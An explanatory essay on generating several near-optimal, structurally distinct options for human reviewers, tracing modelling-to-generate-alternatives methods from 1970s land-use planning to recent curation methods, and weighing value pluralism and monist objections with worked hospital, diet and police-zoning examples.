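# Choosing among several AI-generated answers: whether diverse option sets protect plural values better than one optimum

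## What it means to generate several answers and choose afterwards

Optimisation is the use of mathematics and computers to find the best available option by a stated measure. City planners use it to site hospitals and route school buses, engineers to design power grids, and developers to train AI systems. The measure, called the objective, is a quantity such as cost that the system has to minimise or maximise. The optimum is the option with the best value of that quantity among all the options that satisfy the constraints of budget, law and physics. Optimisation software usually returns only one optimum, and a chatbot that answers a request for advice with a single recommendation similarly gives its user only one option.

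In post-selection, the system generates several candidate answers and a person or group, called the reviewer, chooses among them. The candidates that the reviewer sees are the option set. A modelled objective is a quantity that somebody wrote into the system, while an unmodelled value is something that matters to the people affected by the choice but that nobody wrote in. Post-selection is appealing because the reviewer can act on an unmodelled value, provided that the options differ in it and the reviewer can tell.

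### Four hospital sites

Suppose a city has four places where it could build a hospital.

| Site | Cost (millions) | Evictions (households) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 103 | 5 |
| C | 104 | 12 |
| D | 112 | 0 |

A planner who minimises cost gets site A, which is the correct answer to the planner's question. The output contains no eviction figures because the problem didn't include evictions, so the planner never learns that spending another 3 million would have spared 35 households from eviction.

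Now suppose the planner asks for every site that is nearly as cheap. An option is near-optimal if it is worse than the optimum on the modelled objective by no more than a stated margin, called the slack. If f(x) is the cost of option x and f* is the lowest possible cost, a slack of s admits every feasible x with f(x) ≤ (1 + s) × f*. At 5% the ceiling is 105, which admits A, B and C but excludes D, at 112. D is the only site that evicts nobody, so a reviewer who knew of it might want it. Choosing a 5% slack is a value judgement, though it looks like a technical setting, because it rules out paying 12% more for any advantage before anyone has considered evictions.

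Accepting a slightly suboptimal answer can greatly improve an outcome that the model omits. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem whose only optimum scores 100 on the modelled objective and 1 on a second concern that the model omits. If a score of 99 on the objective is accepted, the score on the second concern can rise from 1 to 100. The paper derives this problem by slightly tilting one constraint of a simpler one, in which a whole line of solutions ties at exactly 100 on the objective while scoring anywhere from 1 to 100 on the omitted concern. Software solving the simpler problem would pick one of the tied solutions arbitrarily. These are toy problems, and the gains in real ones may be smaller.

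To be worth looking at, an option set needs options that are structurally distinct as well as near-optimal, meaning that they differ in what people actually do or say, not just in score or wording. Four versions of site A with the car park in different corners would all pass the 5% test, but they would not be structurally distinct. Colorni and Tsoukiàs, in *Designing alternatives in decision problems*, describe one space for decisions and another for their scores, and plans with similar scores can be far apart in the decision space. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), a family of methods that grew out of public planning, searches for near-optimal plans that are as different from one another as possible.

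A planner who already knows that evictions matter can model them as a second objective. An option is then Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every modelled objective and better on one. Sites A, B and D are Pareto-optimal, but C is not, because B is cheaper and evicts fewer households. Using two objectives therefore keeps A, B and D, while allowing 5% slack on cost keeps A, B and C. Viens and colleagues recommend Pareto methods when a planner knows the extra concern beforehand and can model it, and near-optimal alternatives when the concern is unknown or will not fit in a model, such as a utility regulator's own ranking of the plans.

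The difference matters because a Pareto filter can discard a good option when its list of objectives is incomplete. If C is the only site on a bus line, a reviewer might prefer it to all the others, but the filter has already removed it. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) describes a similar risk in company planning, where a filter that uses only three performance indicators can discard a cheaper plan that managers would prefer once they counted the cost.

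Both methods leave someone with a choice to make. The usual way to avoid this is to fix weights in advance. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a self-driving car's planning software adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use at every time step and takes the trajectory with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. A similar planner for the hospital would minimise cost + w × evictions, where w is the price in millions put on one eviction. It would choose site A if w were below 3/35, or about 86,000 per household, site B between there and 1.8 million, and site D above that. It would not choose site C at any weight.

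A planner who has to name w before seeing the sites cannot know that 0.1 and 1.7 lead to the same hospital while 1.7 and 1.9 lead to different ones. A reviewer who has the table doesn't need w and can decide directly whether sparing 35 households is worth 3 million, and whether sparing the last five is worth another 9 million. Weighting can also rule out a Pareto-optimal site. A fifth site that costs 108 million and evicts 3 households would be Pareto-optimal, since every cheaper site evicts more people and the only site that evicts fewer costs more. But it beats B only if w exceeds 2.5, and it beats D only if w is below about 1.33, so no weight selects it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the general point that training AI systems on weighted sums of rewards assumes a gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another, and cannot reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

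### Plural values and options on a par

The problems with a single score discussed so far are practical. The objective is incomplete, or the weights are hard to guess. Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental because, for certain choices, no correct weights exist.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which cannot all be reduced to one. Its best-known modern defender is the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin argued that the idea of a final solution in which all good things coexist is incoherent, not just unattainable. Liberty, for example, must sometimes give way so that the hungry can eat and the homeless have shelter. "We are doomed to choose," he wrote, "and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." If Berlin is right, money saved and homes kept are not different amounts of the same thing, and a city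 that rightly chooses B has still lost something by choosing it.

Pluralism by itself is compatible with a single score. One can hold that health and home are different goods and still believe that every combination of them has its proper rank. *Value Pluralism* (2006), Elinor Mason's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the philosopher James Griffin defended a view of this kind, on which there may be a single scale for the worth of a life even if the scale does not measure a single value. But a single score cannot represent options that are incommensurable in Joseph Raz's sense, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

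The small improvement argument gives a reason to think that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out Raz's case of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. But if they were exactly equal, a legal career with slightly more pay would be better than the musical one, and to most people it doesn't seem to be. So the two careers are not equal. Anyone torn between sites B and D can apply the same test by imagining that B costs 50,000 less and checking whether the choice is still hard.

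Ruth Chang, who named the argument, draws a further conclusion from it. "Better", "worse" and "equally good" are modelled on the relations between numbers, and Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". Two options are on a par when they are comparable and broadly similar in value, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. To argue that the two are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that one small step in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

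John Broome and others disagree. They think such cases show only that "at least as good as" is vague, as "bald" is. A smaller group thinks that one career really is better but the chooser cannot tell which. The terms are also unsettled. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, keeps "incommensurable" for values with no common unit of measurement, and points out that things without a common unit may still have a clear order.

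If Raz or Chang is right, a single score cannot represent the relation between some options. A score assigns each option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie, and the smallest improvement to either breaks the tie. A score therefore cannot record that B and D are on a par. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang described forcing a ranking on such options as a distortion of value, and argued that AI systems should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people.

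Pareto methods avoid the forced ranking, but Wang shows that they do not identify the hard choices either. A site that cost 99 and evicted 4,000 households would be Pareto-optimal because it was the cheapest, but it would not present a hard choice. A person still has to examine the options. Wang's example of how to divide the work properly is a study of liver transplants in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance for each, and discarded the rules that did worse on every measure. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

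On Raz's account, reasons often only make options eligible, and the will picks among them. This seems to fit post-selection, but Mason objects that it suits a choice between a banana and a pear better than a moral choice, where it looks like plumping, or picking arbitrarily. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, is stricter than Raz. She permits a coin flip between options that one cannot compare, but never between options on a par merely because they are on a par. When options are on a par, the chooser has to commit to one. If that is so, a reviewer who clicks on an option at random has not done the job, even when every option was good.

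### The monist's reply

A monist, who holds that there is only one basic value, will find much of this unnecessary. The monist would argue that the planner left the evictions out of the objective, and that counting them by how much they actually reduce human well-being would identify the right site.

Monists also have answers to the philosophical arguments. Pluralists point out that people can rationally regret what they gave up even after choosing correctly, which seems odd if the better option contained more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replies that a monist can regret it too, because giving one person ten units of pleasure instead of giving another person five leaves the second person without. Mason doubts that this captures a specifically *moral* loss, since only the total matters on the monist's own theory. Shifting trade-offs do not prove that there are many values either, because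 a single value with diminishing returns also produces them. The tenth doughnut, for example, adds less to a life than the first.

The reply's practical argument seems stronger. A reviewer who picks B over both A and D has acted as though avoiding an eviction were worth between 86,000 and 1.8 million. The reviewer might as well state a figure, let others check it, and apply it to the next hospital.

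Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, offer an engineering version of this. They want analysts to model everyone's preferences first, combine them into one function and maximise that function over all feasible designs. They argue that filtering designs before asking people what they prefer can discard the best one. They constructed six small problems, each with two measured quantities, and in three of them the most preferred design was missing from the Pareto-optimal set. In one of those three, a person wants the first quantity as low as possible and the second at a target in the middle of its range. A Pareto filter has to treat either more or less of each quantity as better, and under every combination of these directions only a corner of the range survives. The design the person wants lies between two corners, so the filter always removes it.

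As Özer and Wolfert say, six constructed problems disprove a guarantee but do not show how often the failure occurs. The failure also comes more from the choice of objectives than from choosing afterwards. If the second quantity is replaced with its distance from the target, the preferred design is Pareto-optimal again. But someone has to know about the target to make that change, so their warning still applies to any filter built on a careless list of objectives. Their remedy has a similar weakness, because the function they maximise contains only the preferences that people could state before they saw any designs. It omits any value that nobody thought to mention, just as the planner's cost omitted the evictions.

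A monist, who believes that a single perfect objective exists, may still want several options because they doubt that they have written that objective down correctly. *Solution Pluralism, Deliberation, and Metaheuristics* (Kimbrough, 2013) argues that having several good solutions is most useful when the objective is a proxy for something larger and less well defined. In 2011, Kimbrough's team entered a public contest to redraw Philadelphia's council districts and won the prize for the most compact plan. The team then testified that the city should not adopt it. They had found 116 plans that were legally valid and kept every ward whole, and they offered many of these as starting points for deliberation.

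Another objection comes from the pluralist side. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) agrees with Berlin that there are no correct weights, but argues that a set of Pareto-optimal options only postpones the weighing. To act, the system must apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human, and asking a human every time does not scale. Post-selection means asking a human. The problem of scale is serious for a self-driving car, which has to pick a trajectory many times a minute, but matters little for a city that builds one hospital in a decade.

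### Four questions for the cases

Whether the method protects plural values is therefore partly a matter of fact, and it divides into four questions that actual cases can answer.

People can choose well only if the set contains options they would want. Site D was missing at a slack of 5%, so people deliberating over A, B and C could not have chosen it. Colorni and Tsoukiàs complain that textbooks begin with "a given set of alternatives" when in practice someone always has to construct the set, and even the best option in a bad set is bad. The same applies to a chatbot's answers. One standard for a complete set of answers is Overton pluralism, which means covering the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.

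Reviewers who are given several options may still not see the differences that matter. If the table of sites had no column for evictions, a reviewer could compare all four options without learning how they differ on evictions. There may also be too many options to review. A Pareto-optimal set can have thousands of members, and *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats selecting a few to represent the rest as a separate problem.

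A person's choice is weaker evidence of their values than it looks. Wang imagines a traveller picking Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The recorded choice would look the same in all three cases, and it would also look the same if a reviewer just took whichever site was at the top of a list.

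The households at site A have more at stake than the planner, but nothing in the method gives them a say in which option is chosen. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes pluralism in a system's outputs from pluralism in who has authority over how to frame the problem, which categories to use and who can appeal. An option set provides the first but can easily lack the second. In Philadelphia, the city council had the authority, and it adopted a map that was not among the 116. The map split existing wards and, in Kimbrough's judgement, was still quite gerrymandered.

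## Land-use planning and the first methods for generating alternatives

Engineers and planners who doubted their own models' answers developed the first methods for generating alternatives. By the 1970s they could use linear programming, a technique for problems in which every cost and constraint is a weighted sum, to site sewage plants or divide a county between housing, industry and farmland. Liebman (1976), in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, noted that formal optimisation had not been widely accepted for such problems because their constraints are fuzzy and their objectives vague. E. Downey Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, criticised the aim of getting "the answer" from a model.

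Brill, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that models leave out important parts of a planning problem. Adding objectives does not fix this, because people's preferences can be uneven. An indifference curve joins combinations of results that someone likes equally well, such as pairs of cost and commuting time that a council regards as equivalent. If the curve is wavy, several plans can each look better than every plan similar to them, and a planner who improves a plan in small steps may get stuck at any of them. Brill also complained that the models ignored how a plan distributes income, and wanted to keep costs and benefits in their original units, according to notes on the article by the blog WR Discussions (2009). Brill proposed using models to produce plans that people could examine, take apart and improve.

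Optimised plans did sometimes succeed in practice. *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan* (Bammi and Bammi, 1979) described a plan for DuPage County, Illinois, produced by a model with several objectives. Thirty-one of the county's 32 municipalities accepted it, and they asked for revisions on only 0.5% of the land. An earlier model, presented in *Land use planning* (Bammi and Bammi, 1975), allocated land among ten uses while limiting conflict between uses, travel distance and environmental damage and keeping the plan fiscally sound. The DuPage result is evidence that optimisation can be useful in public planning. But a municipality that accepts the only plan offered shows that it finds the plan acceptable, and it might still have preferred another.

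### Why the best plan may be a dominated one

Brill's strongest argument is that the best plan may be among the "dominated" options, which Pareto methods discard. This can happen when a model omits something important, as with the hospital site on the bus line.

Suppose hospital site A is 3 million cheaper than site B and quieter, with a noise score of 5 rather than 6, but evicts 35 more households. A planner who models only cost and noise will find that A dominates B, so no weighting of the two will select B. Once evictions are included, neither site dominates the other.

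If an option is Pareto-optimal on cost and noise, adding evictions as an objective removes it from the Pareto set only if another option has the same cost and noise but evicts fewer people. Except for such ties, a new objective can only add options to the set. A planner who forgets an objective therefore gets a set that is too small, and cannot tell from the set that B is missing.

*Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Shoou-Yuh Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) gave two reasons why modeling every objective that might matter often fails: some objectives are hard to measure, and computing the whole Pareto set may be impractical when there are many more than two. The paper also observed that many plans along a Pareto frontier barely differ. A long list of objectives also makes Pareto filtering less selective, because any option that is the sole best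 on even one objective is kept.

The alternative is to search all the near-optimal options, including dominated ones. This requires choosing a slack for each modelled objective. With a slack of 5% on cost and 20% on noise, the ceilings are 105 million for cost and 6 for noise, and site B qualifies. If the slack on noise is 10%, its ceiling falls to 5.5 and B is excluded. The search will include the best plan only if that plan is slightly worse at most on the modelled objectives. Brill's argument proves that the best plan can be dominated, but it gives no reason to expect that the difference will be small.

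### Hop, Skip and Jump

Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, turned this idea into a procedure called Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ). HSJ represents a plan x as a list of numbers, such as the hectares of each land use in each district. For a single cost f(x), it works as follows.

1. Find the feasible plan with the lowest cost, f*.
2. Choose a slack s and set a ceiling T = (1 + s) × f*.
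3. Let K be the set of variables that are above zero in the plan just found. Minimise the sum of x_k over all k in K, subject to f(x) ≤ T and the original constraints.
4. Add to K every variable that is above zero in the new plan, and repeat step 3. Stop when the plans no longer change or there are enough of them.

When a model has several objectives, each gets its own ceiling, f_j(x) ≤ T_j, as *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) describes. The original objectives become constraints, and the new objective is to use as little as possible of whatever the earlier plans used.

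Suppose a town needs 100 hectares of new housing, and the north, the east and the south each have room for all of it. A hectare costs 1.00 million in the north, 1.04 million in the east and 1.08 million in the south. The cheapest plan builds everything in the north for 100 million. With 5% slack, a plan can cost up to 105 million. HSJ first minimises the hectares in the north, and gets them to zero by building everything in the east for 104 million. Next it minimises the total for north and east. The lowest total within the limit is 37.5 hectares, all in the north, with the other 62.5 in the south, which costs exactly 105 million. K now contains all three areas, and their total is always 100 hectares, so HSJ has nothing left to minimise.

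The town gets three quite different plans, but partly by luck. Building 75 hectares in the east and 25 in the south would also leave the north empty and stay under the ceiling. If the software had returned that plan in the first round, K would already have contained all three areas and the search would have ended with two plans.

K accumulates so that HSJ moves away from every plan it has already found. An earlier method by Church and Huber looked for plans that shared few sites with the optimum, but Chang and colleagues noted that plans found this way may still resemble each other.

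Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, applied HSJ to the economist George Stigler's 1945 problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of nine nutrients from a list of 77 foods. The optimum costs 10.86 cents a day in 1939 prices and consists of wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, dried navy beans and a little beef liver. The cheapest diet in a linear program of this kind never needs more foods than there are nutrient requirements, which is why it is so monotonous. Willis and Petraglia generated six alternatives at each of two slacks, measuring each food by the money spent on it.

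| Slack | Cost of each alternative (cents) | First alternative: spent on foods in the optimum | Sixth alternative: spent on foods in any earlier diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.07 | 9.30 | 10.48 |
| 10% | 11.90 | 5.92 | 9.70 |

With 2% slack, the first alternative is mostly the old diet with some evaporated milk and lard. With 10%, it contains no beans, which took more than half the budget in the optimum. A diet with none of the original foods costs 40% more than the optimum. The last column shows that HSJ's diets quickly become less novel. By the sixth round, even with 10% slack, 82% of the spending goes to foods already used in earlier diets. The reviewer can also mix these diets, because any blend of two adequate diets under a cost ceiling is also adequate and under the ceiling. Mixing works for hectares of housing too, but not for hospitals, which can't be built in fractions.

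The 1982 paper illustrated HSJ with a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, formulated as a linear program with several objectives. HSJ produced plans that scored well on all the modelled objectives but arranged land uses in very different patterns. Brill, Chang and Hopkins judged the differences by inspecting the plans and using simple numerical measures. Viens and colleagues trace the name MGA to this early work, although several research communities developed similar techniques independently. MGA later spread to energy planning, where DeCarolis revived it, according to *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023).

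### Five plans for Hickory Creek

In a companion study, *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981) modelled the watershed of Hickory Creek in Will County, Illinois. The model assigned one of ten land uses to each part of the watershed: farming, recreation, or urban development at one of four densities, with or without basins to hold back storm water. It maximised economic rent, roughly what the land earns minus flood damage.

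Because this model solved the problem one stretch of stream at a time, Hopkins and colleagues did not use HSJ. Instead, they penalized any land use that an earlier plan had put in the same place. With the full penalty, the first new plan changed all but two of the land-use decisions and lost 11% of the rent. The second lost 41% and still repeated many earlier decisions. They then cut the penalty to a tenth of its original size and obtained five alternatives, all within 10% of the maximum rent.

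The peak flow out of the watershed was 20,000 cubic feet per second in the optimal plan and ranged from 18,000 to 30,000 across the alternatives. The objective assigned no value to this flow, though it would matter to people living downstream. The plans also differed on development in the city of Joliet. The optimum and the first alternative included storm-water basins along most of Spring Creek, which made urban development in Joliet possible. The other four plans left out that development to keep the rent near the maximum. Hopkins and colleagues added that moving the industrial zones would change which communities collected the tax.

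This is good evidence that plans with similar scores can differ on things people care about, but weaker evidence that anyone would have chosen differently, because no planner or resident of the watershed took part. Most of the range in outflow was also above the optimal plan's figure, so someone worried about flooding might have seen all the alternatives and still chosen the optimum.

### Plans that differ in the wrong way

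MGA depends on the assumption that options far apart in their modelled variables will also differ on unmodelled values. Hopkins and colleagues wrote that people can apply knowledge the model lacks only if that knowledge lets them see the options as different. Chang and colleagues went further and said their methods were designed to produce plans that differ on the omitted issues, although the computer can compare plans only on the variables in the model.

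How much the Hickory Creek alternatives differ depends on what counts as a difference. Hopkins and colleagues generated the five alternatives twice, setting the penalty differently each time. In the first alternative from one run, the computer counted 41 new land uses outside the floodplain, out of a possible 67. Of these, 31 were storm-water basins being added or removed, so only ten places changed from one kind of use to another. The basins might matter a great deal to someone concerned about flooding, but a person who cares about the character of a neighbourhood might count only the other ten changes.

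Hopkins and colleagues gave another example of the problem. One plan could keep the flow low in every part of a stream and another could keep it high throughout. The plans would share no flow level, but both would be equally steady, so a reviewer who cared only about steadiness would see no difference between them. The researchers noted that such variation often represents stability over time or fairness, which formal models frequently leave out.

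Willis and Petraglia's diets allow a more direct check, because the paper lists the foods in each one. Suppose the person choosing eats no animal products, a value that Stigler's problem leaves out. At 10% slack, the optimum and all six HSJ alternatives contain liver, lard, milk or cheese, so this person could not accept any of them. Willis and Petraglia also generated 18 diets by a cruder method, which gives every food a random weight and optimises the weighted total under the same cost ceiling. At least four of these contain only plant foods, including one made of wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, navy beans and a little sugar. Six diets picked at random from the 18 would have included a plant-only one about 84% of the time.

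HSJ missed these diets because it treats liver, lard, milk and cheese as separate foods, so replacing one with another counts as variety. A person who avoided only meat and lard could have chosen from two of the six alternatives. This example covers one small problem and one value, so it cannot show how often HSJ fails, only that a search for the greatest difference can miss an important kind of option that a random search finds easily. Someone who noticed the gap could tell the modeller to exclude animal products and run the search again, which is close to the back-and-forth between person and machine that Brill had in mind in 1979.

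The modeller's choice of variables also partly determines which differences between alternatives the reviewer will see. Chang and colleagues tested HSJ on a wastewater treatment plan, in which some variables give the capacity of each plant and others record whether a site has a plant. Adding the two kinds together requires a scaling factor for the importance of location relative to size. They thought this factor would be difficult to set before anyone had looked at the alternatives, so they suggested using only one kind of variable at a time, either capacity or location.

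HSJ can also push every alternative in the same direction, because it minimises the use of whatever earlier solutions used. This does little harm when a town must still build 100 hectares or a person must still eat enough calories. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, applied HSJ to switching transmission lines on and off. Nothing fixes the total number of lines in use, so HSJ favours grids with fewer connected lines. Grid operators usually prefer spare routes, so the method works against a value missing from the model instead of exploring it. Crozier also tried the reverse rule, which rewards switching on the lines that the last plan left off, and found that the choice of rule drastically changed the number and quality of the solutions.

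Some of Crozier's results also support generating alternatives. On 13 test networks, a simplified model of the grid had produced switching decisions that were impossible under more realistic physics. Searching for alternatives found a workable solution for each network. In this case, the simplified model had omitted a physical fact that a computer could check afterwards, so no person had to choose.

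Studies have repeatedly found that HSJ also has trouble reaching extreme plans, as *What is redundant and what is not?* (2022) notes. To reach such plans, the paper adds extra search goals to SPORES, a related energy-planning algorithm. This matters for plural values because a person who cares intensely about one thing may want an extreme plan.

### Putting the alternatives in front of people

Hopkins and colleagues concluded in 1981 that only trials with real or simulated problem-solvers could show whether MGA was useful. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, reported experimental evidence that a person working with a computer performs better after seeing a few dissimilar alternatives than after seeing a set of similar ones. Sensitivity analysis, which was a standard way of giving decision makers more than one answer, re-solves a model after small changes to its numbers and tends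 to produce similar alternatives.

That result supports the central design choice of MGA, which is to devote the reviewer's limited attention to varied options. It is weaker evidence about whether people need the computer's alternatives at all. A blogger who took notes on Brill's 1979 article suspected that a human planner would easily be as creative as a computer, and comparing a varied set with a uniform one does not test this.

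Performance is also hard to measure when values are plural. To say that one group decided better than another, an experimenter needs a standard for a good decision. That standard can include considerations the computer model lacks, so an experiment can test whether people use varied options to make up for an incomplete model. But if Raz or Ruth Chang is right about hard choices, one person could pick site B and another site D after equally careful thought, and no score would show that either had decided better.

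## How many options to show, and how different they should be

A reviewer can examine only a few options, so the designer of an option set has to decide how many to include and which differences between them matter. HSJ looked for plans that reused as little as possible from earlier plans, whether or not anyone cared about the difference. Generative curation, the method Li and Zhu propose in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* (2024), instead looks for a small set whose best option is likely to be worth as much as possible to the reviewer.

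### The value of the best of several options

Li and Zhu split the value of an option a to the reviewer into two parts:

ℓ(a) = Y(a) + U(a)

Y(a) is the value of option a predicted from what the model measures, such as cost. U(a) is the remainder, which comes from unmodelled values and averages zero among options with the same measurements. The computer can calculate Y but not U. The reviewer sees m options and picks the one with the highest ℓ.

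When the options score about equally on Y, the expected value of the reviewer's pick is roughly the average Y plus the expected highest U. Li and Zhu prove that this approximation is off by at most 2δ, where δ is an upper bound on how far the options' Y scores are expected to differ from a common level.

The gain from having a choice is the expected U of the best option. Suppose the options' U values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of two options then has an expected U of 0.56, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. The fourth option adds 0.18 and the fifth adds 0.13, and the best of 20 reaches only 1.87. Li and Zhu show that the gain from m options is at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations, however the options are related.

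The loss on the modelled objective must be subtracted from this gain. Suppose that unmodelled considerations typically change the value of a hospital site by 4 million, and that a city is shown five unrelated sites that cost on average 3 million more than the cheapest site. Being able to choose among them is worth about 4.7 million, which leaves a net gain of 1.7 million. If unmodelled considerations typically change a site's value by only 2 million, being able to choose is worth 2.3 million, and the city would do better on average to take the cheapest site. The right slack therefore depends on how much the model leaves out, which can't be learned from the model itself.

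Subtracting the average loss underestimates the gain if the set includes the optimum, because the reviewer can fall back on it. Suppose the set has two unrelated options, the optimum and an alternative that is worse by one standard deviation. Subtracting the average loss of 0.5 from 0.56 leaves 0.06, but the exact gain is 0.20, because a careful reviewer picks the alternative only when its unmodelled value makes up for the loss. This is a good reason to always include the optimum.

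Real options are usually related. If every pair has a correlation of r, each U consists of a part common to all the options, with variance r, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − r. Choosing among the options can improve only the second part, so the gain has to be multiplied by √(1 − r). Five options correlated at 0.9 give a gain of 1.16 × √0.1, or 0.37, which is less than the gain from two independent options. It would take 17 options correlated at 0.9 to match those two. A city council therefore gains little from seeing many versions of site A with the car park in different corners.

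### Which differences count

Options are rarely all equally correlated, so Li and Zhu use a kernel, κ(a, b), which gives the correlation between the unmodelled values of options a and b. They measure a set's diversity by its Gaussian width, the expected maximum of normal variables with those correlations. A set is diverse by this measure if the reviewer is likely to value its options differently, even when they look similar in the model's own variables.

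For example, the unmodelled values of HSJ's liver and cheese diets are almost perfectly correlated for someone who eats no animal products, so offering both barely widens the choice.

The best set depends heavily on the kernel. Li and Zhu show that if options fall into categories and the reviewer values everything within a category equally, each category should be equally likely to appear. A designer who divided the diets into those with and without animal products would then make about half the options plant-only.

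Suppose instead that the options lie along a line, such as plans with 0 to 100 hectares of parkland, and that the reviewer's values change very smoothly along it. The best policy draws only from the two ends, because a very smooth preference is nearly a straight line over this range, so the reviewer wants either as much parkland as possible or as little as possible. This policy works badly for anyone who thinks 50 hectares is ideal. If small changes in the plan can matter a lot to the reviewer, the best policy covers the whole range but still favours the ends.

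A designer therefore has to guess how unmodelled values vary before knowing what they are. I think this is still better than picking a distance measure for convenience, because the guess is explicit and planners can argue about it.

A reviewer can also correct the estimates of U by choosing between two options, because Li and Zhu's formulas then update the estimate for every related option. If two unrelated options score equally on Y and the reviewer prefers one, its estimated U rises by 0.56 standard deviations. The estimate for a third option, correlated at 0.5 with the preferred option and 0 with the other, rises by 0.28.

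Li and Zhu's main version also draws each option independently, which keeps the mathematics manageable but wastes places in a small set. In the parkland case, two independent draws come from the same end half the time, leaving the reviewer with no choice. A designer could avoid this by picking one plan from each end.

### Building the sets and testing them

Li and Zhu offer two ways to build the sets. For problems with continuous quantities, they train a neural network that turns random numbers into options. At each training step, they draw trial sets from the network, simulate many possible patterns of unmodelled value, and adjust the network to raise the average Y plus σ times the Gaussian width. σ is the assumed standard deviation of unmodelled value, so a higher σ leads to more varied options that score lower on the modelled objective.

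For problems with discrete choices, such as routes or schedules, they use an iterative search that keeps a list of recent options. The search estimates how much each possible new option would add to the Gaussian width of sets drawn from that list. An optimiser then finds the option with the best combination of Y, added width and a little random noise, and this option replaces the oldest one on the list.

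They tested both methods on artificial problems with 20 options in each set and repeated each test 50 times. The table gives the average regret, which is the value of the best option that exists minus the value of the best option in the set. In the knapsack problem, the options are ways of packing a selection of ten items under a weight limit.

| Method | One variable | Two variables | Knapsack |
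|---|---|---|---|
| Curation, neural network | 0.005 | 0.573 | not tested |
| Curation, iterative search | 0.002 | 0.695 | 0.049 |
| Optimising Y alone | 0.261 | 1.70 | 0.696 |
| Optimising Y with added noise | 0.159 | 1.44 | 0.440 |
| Maximising distance between options | 0.110 | 1.41 | 0.424 |
| Random options | 0.215 | 2.21 | 1.31 |

Diversity alone does not explain these results. On the two-variable problem, the distance-based method's sets were slightly more diverse than the neural network's by Li and Zhu's own correlation-based score, but its regret was more than twice as high. Random options were the most diverse and did worst. However, the tests favour curation because the simulated preferences came from a Gaussian process, which the method assumes but real preferences may not follow.

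Li and Zhu also used the iterative search to divide 78 small areas of Atlanta among six police patrol zones so that the zones had similar workloads, estimated from emergency calls between 2013 and 2017. An earlier optimisation model had produced a plan with the smallest possible variance in workload, but the police department rejected it because its boundaries ignored traffic and cut off access to some highways.

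The zones in use before 2019 had a workload variance of 16.77. Li and Zhu show four plans from their method, with variances of 7.99, 8.01, 8.72 and 8.73, and the second plan closely resembles the one the department adopted in 2019. This is encouraging, but they noticed the resemblance afterwards, and nobody in the department chose from the set. They had no data on what the police wanted, so they again measured regret with simulated preferences. With five plans in each set, their method did better than all the others they compared when σ was between 10 and 1,000, so a user would need at least a rough idea of how much unmodelled values matter. The model includes the zones' residents only as a source of emergency calls.

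### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has always recognised the best option. Suppose instead that the reviewer misjudges each option by a random amount with standard deviation t, and picks whichever looks best. For equally good scores on Y, the expected gain becomes

e × (1 − r) / √(1 − r + t²)

where e is the gain from the same number of independent options and a perfect reviewer. The option that looks best is partly good and partly overrated, and the formula removes the overrated part.

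| Option set | No error | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 independent | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 5 independent | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 5 correlated at 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Reviewers' errors do the most harm when options are similar. An error as large as the spread in unmodelled value (t = 1) removes 29% of the gain from independent options but 70% of the gain from options correlated at 0.9, because the real differences between correlated options are much smaller than the error. If five independent options each lose half a standard deviation on the modelled objective, the net gain falls from 0.66 with a perfect reviewer to 0.32 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2. Adding options can also reduce the gain if it makes reviewers less careful. Before subtracting any loss on the modelled objective, a reviewer who judges three options with t = 1 gains 0.60,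 but one who judges five with t = 2 gains only 0.52.

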